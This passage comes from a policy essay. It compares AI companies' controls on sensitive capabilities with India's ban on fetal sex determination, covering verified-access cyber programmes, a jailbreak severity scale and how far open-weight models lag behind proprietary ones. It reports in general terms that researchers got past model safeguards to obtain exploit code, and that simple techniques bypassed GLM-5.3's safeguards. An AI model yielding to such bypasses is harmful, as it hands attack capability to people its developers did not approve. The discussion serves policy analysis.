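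Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by getting past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If that is right, the suspension withheld something the public could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check.

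It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags a larger number of harmless coding requests.

A rule that depends on a fact about the user can work no better than the company's means of checking that fact. Location is easier to check than nationality because an internet address usually reveals the user's country, though users can disguise it with a little effort. India could therefore plausibly order companies to stop telling users in India the sex of a fetus. If the order also covered Indian couples in Bangkok, companies would be in the position Anthropic was in that June and would have to block everyone or ignore the order.

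Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people can find it

A trick that got a chatbot to identify the sex of a fetus would score low on the second criterion, because it unlocks only one task, and perhaps on the first. But a family needs only that one task. A company that used this scale to prioritize fixes might leave the trick in place for a long time, even if it were widely known in India.

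### Who gets verified, and how

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive functions. In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and how the model at each level responds when a user asks for working code to attack a publicly known flaw, in order to check that a repair worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the attack and a practice server to test it on, but declines to run the attack against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber does run the attack against a live address, and OpenAI offers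 it to a smaller group under stricter checks.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. Vetted customers therefore mostly get permission to use capabilities that GPT-5.5 already has. Safeguards still block even verified defenders from using the model to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems.

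Individuals prove their identity on a web page, and companies apply through their OpenAI representative, according to the cybersecurity site Botcrawl. Since June, individuals with access to the most permissive models have had to use a login that resists phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. An organisation can instead attest that its own login system resists phishing. These rules matter because anyone who steals a verified account also gets its privileges.

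OpenAI's announcement mentions monitoring for misuse but doesn't list what the company records. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit use of the permissive models by customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, and by customers who come through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who they are. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Mythos 5, Fable 5 or any later model that is at least as capable.

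Biology has similar arrangements on a smaller scale. Some researchers have access to Mythos 5, and when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a less restricted version for vetted life-science customers.

### A company in the medical council's place

Under these programmes, people get access to a sensitive service because of their profession and can lose it if they abuse it. This works like the professional gatekeeper system, except that a company does the work of the licensing body.

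In some ways the company is better placed to enforce a ban than an Indian medical council. A company that keeps conversations has the actual request and answer, whereas Form F contains what the doctor chose to write. The company can also close an account in seconds, while the councils can be slow to discipline a doctor.

But a council works under a statute, and a doctor can challenge its decisions in court, whereas a company writes its own criteria and can change them at any time. The company also earns money from the customers it admits, which gives it a reason to be lenient that a council shouldn't have.

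Z.ai, a Chinese developer, objects to restricting access in this way. It argued that tools for cyber defence should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. They also reported that the American company Hugging Face had defended itself against an attack with one of Z.ai's open-weight models. Rural doctors could make a similar complaint about a scan-reading service open only to verified radiologists, since few radiologists work in villages.

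For fetal scans, a company could ask for the clinic's registration certificate and check it with the Appropriate Authority. This would show that the user is a registered doctor, but not that the doctor is honest. The radiologist who scanned Manisha in the desert had a registered centre in Jaipur and would have passed this check. Verification would still be useful if it stopped operators who can't read a scan from using the model.

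A doctor could rent out a verified account, just as some rent out a second scanner. The company might notice if one clinic's account sent images from a dozen districts. It would have more trouble detecting an account that a doctor lent to a single operator nearby.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many applicants it turned away, or how often verified users abused their access. Without those numbers, it's hard to judge whether the checks work or merely inconvenience people who would have behaved well anyway.

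### Rules that only the user can break

The easiest restriction to impose is a sentence in the terms of use. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its usage policies, which now forbid customers to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Some journalists took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that the rule was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

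The rule binds people who use the model but doesn't stop the model from answering. It changes very little for someone asking about their own symptoms. It matters most for a business that builds a medical app on OpenAI's technology with no doctor involved, because OpenAI can end that business's access.

It also suits India's ban poorly. Telling a couple that the fetus is a girl is hardly advice, and in India a licence makes the disclosure lawful only in narrow medical cases. A term that forbade using the model to learn fetal sex where that is illegal would fit better. It would give the company clear grounds to close an account and might help its managers argue that they had shown "all due diligence" under section 26. The rules under the PCPNDT Act already require every Indian clinic to display a similar notice, which says that disclosing fetal sex is prohibited, and clinics that sell the test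 anyway presumably display it too.

Terms are weaker still for open-weight models. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids the unlicensed practice of any profession, including medicine, but Meta can't see what people do with their copies. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model under the MIT licence in 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article. That licence doesn't limit how people use the model.

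### Resold accounts and second-hand scanners

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to attackers combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets a customer's programs use a model on the developer's servers, and a reseller sells that access to people the developer never approved.

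People can get around restrictions on AI models in ways that closely resemble India's trade in ultrasound machines. An approved customer who resells access to a model is like a registered doctor who rents out a scanner for somebody else to use. An open-weight model is more like a refurbished scanner that never appears in any register.

AI models differ from ultrasound scanners in two ways. An AI company can cut off a resold connection once it finds it, while a manufacturer can't disable an ordinary scanner remotely. But a scanner costs money and can be in only one place at a time, while anyone can copy a downloaded model for almost nothing. Officials can at least seal a scanner, but in December 2025 Karnataka's health minister was still calling for regulation of portable scanners, according to Court Kutchehry's *Why Misuse of Portable Ultrasound Machines for Sex Determination* (2025), more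 than two decades after the Supreme Court told officials to seal the unregistered ones.

The NCSC did not say how many attacks involved open models or resold access, so its account doesn't show which was more common. It said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI changed the speed, persistence and price of the attacks.

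A fall in price could matter even more for sex selection, since India's ban seems to have worked mainly on families who couldn't afford an illegal test. Open-weight models are cheap to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Reading a single picture would take a tiny fraction of that computing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but this didn't hinder the testers much because they could simply ask again.

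### How far behind open-weight models are

A restriction on the best models can delay everyone else only until a comparable open-weight model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that delay as the number of days since a proprietary model on public sale first matched the open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

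Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones tend to be longer for particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier proprietary models on a cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes a test in which models reasoned about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs of half-built pieces.

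| Skill | Date of estimate | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | AISI |
| Cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Reasoning about furniture photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

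The most recent evidence on cyberattacks is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks about five months after Anthropic released it, and AISI thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

The true lag may be somewhat longer than the general figures. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The public gap may be smaller because some open-weight models had seen the questions in training. Developers may also have stronger models they haven't released.

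No one has measured how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones at reading fetal scans. The furniture test is probably the closest comparison, because it involves working out from a picture how parts fit together, but the tasks aren't very similar. For a narrow skill, there may be no lag. On Fetal-Gauge, a small open-weight model scored well above GPT-5 after fine-tuning. Open-weight models could also lag behind and still be good enough. If today's can tell the sex of a fetus from a clear picture, restricting future proprietary models won't delay access to that ability.

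### What a few months can achieve

Glasswing is the best example of a company using such a delay. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, for Anthropic, 2026) reports that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3, a comparable open-weight model, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. Z.ai had held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques still got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

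Finding ten thousand flaws doesn't protect anybody until users install the repairs. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the repairs but not yet sent them to users. So part of the head start is wasted if repairs reach users slowly, and the repairs themselves can help attackers.

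Indian institutions would find it hard to do much in the present lag of 93 days. The original Act came into force 468 days after Parliament passed it, about five times as long. Three months might be enough for the health ministry to tell clinics which images patients may take home, but amending the penalties for outsiders would probably take longer.

A delay does have some value even if nobody uses it to prepare, because pregnancies during those months go ahead without the new tool. Suppose that free scan reading would add 10% to the 480,000 sex-selective abortions a year that Bhalotra and Cochrane estimated. Then:

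abortions avoided by the delay = 48,000 × 93 ÷ 365 ≈ 12,000

The 10% is a guess, and the 480,000 is an old estimate. The calculation also assumes that every leading company holds back the skill, that open-weight models don't yet have it, and that families could get usable images. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the delay prevents far fewer abortions, perhaps none.
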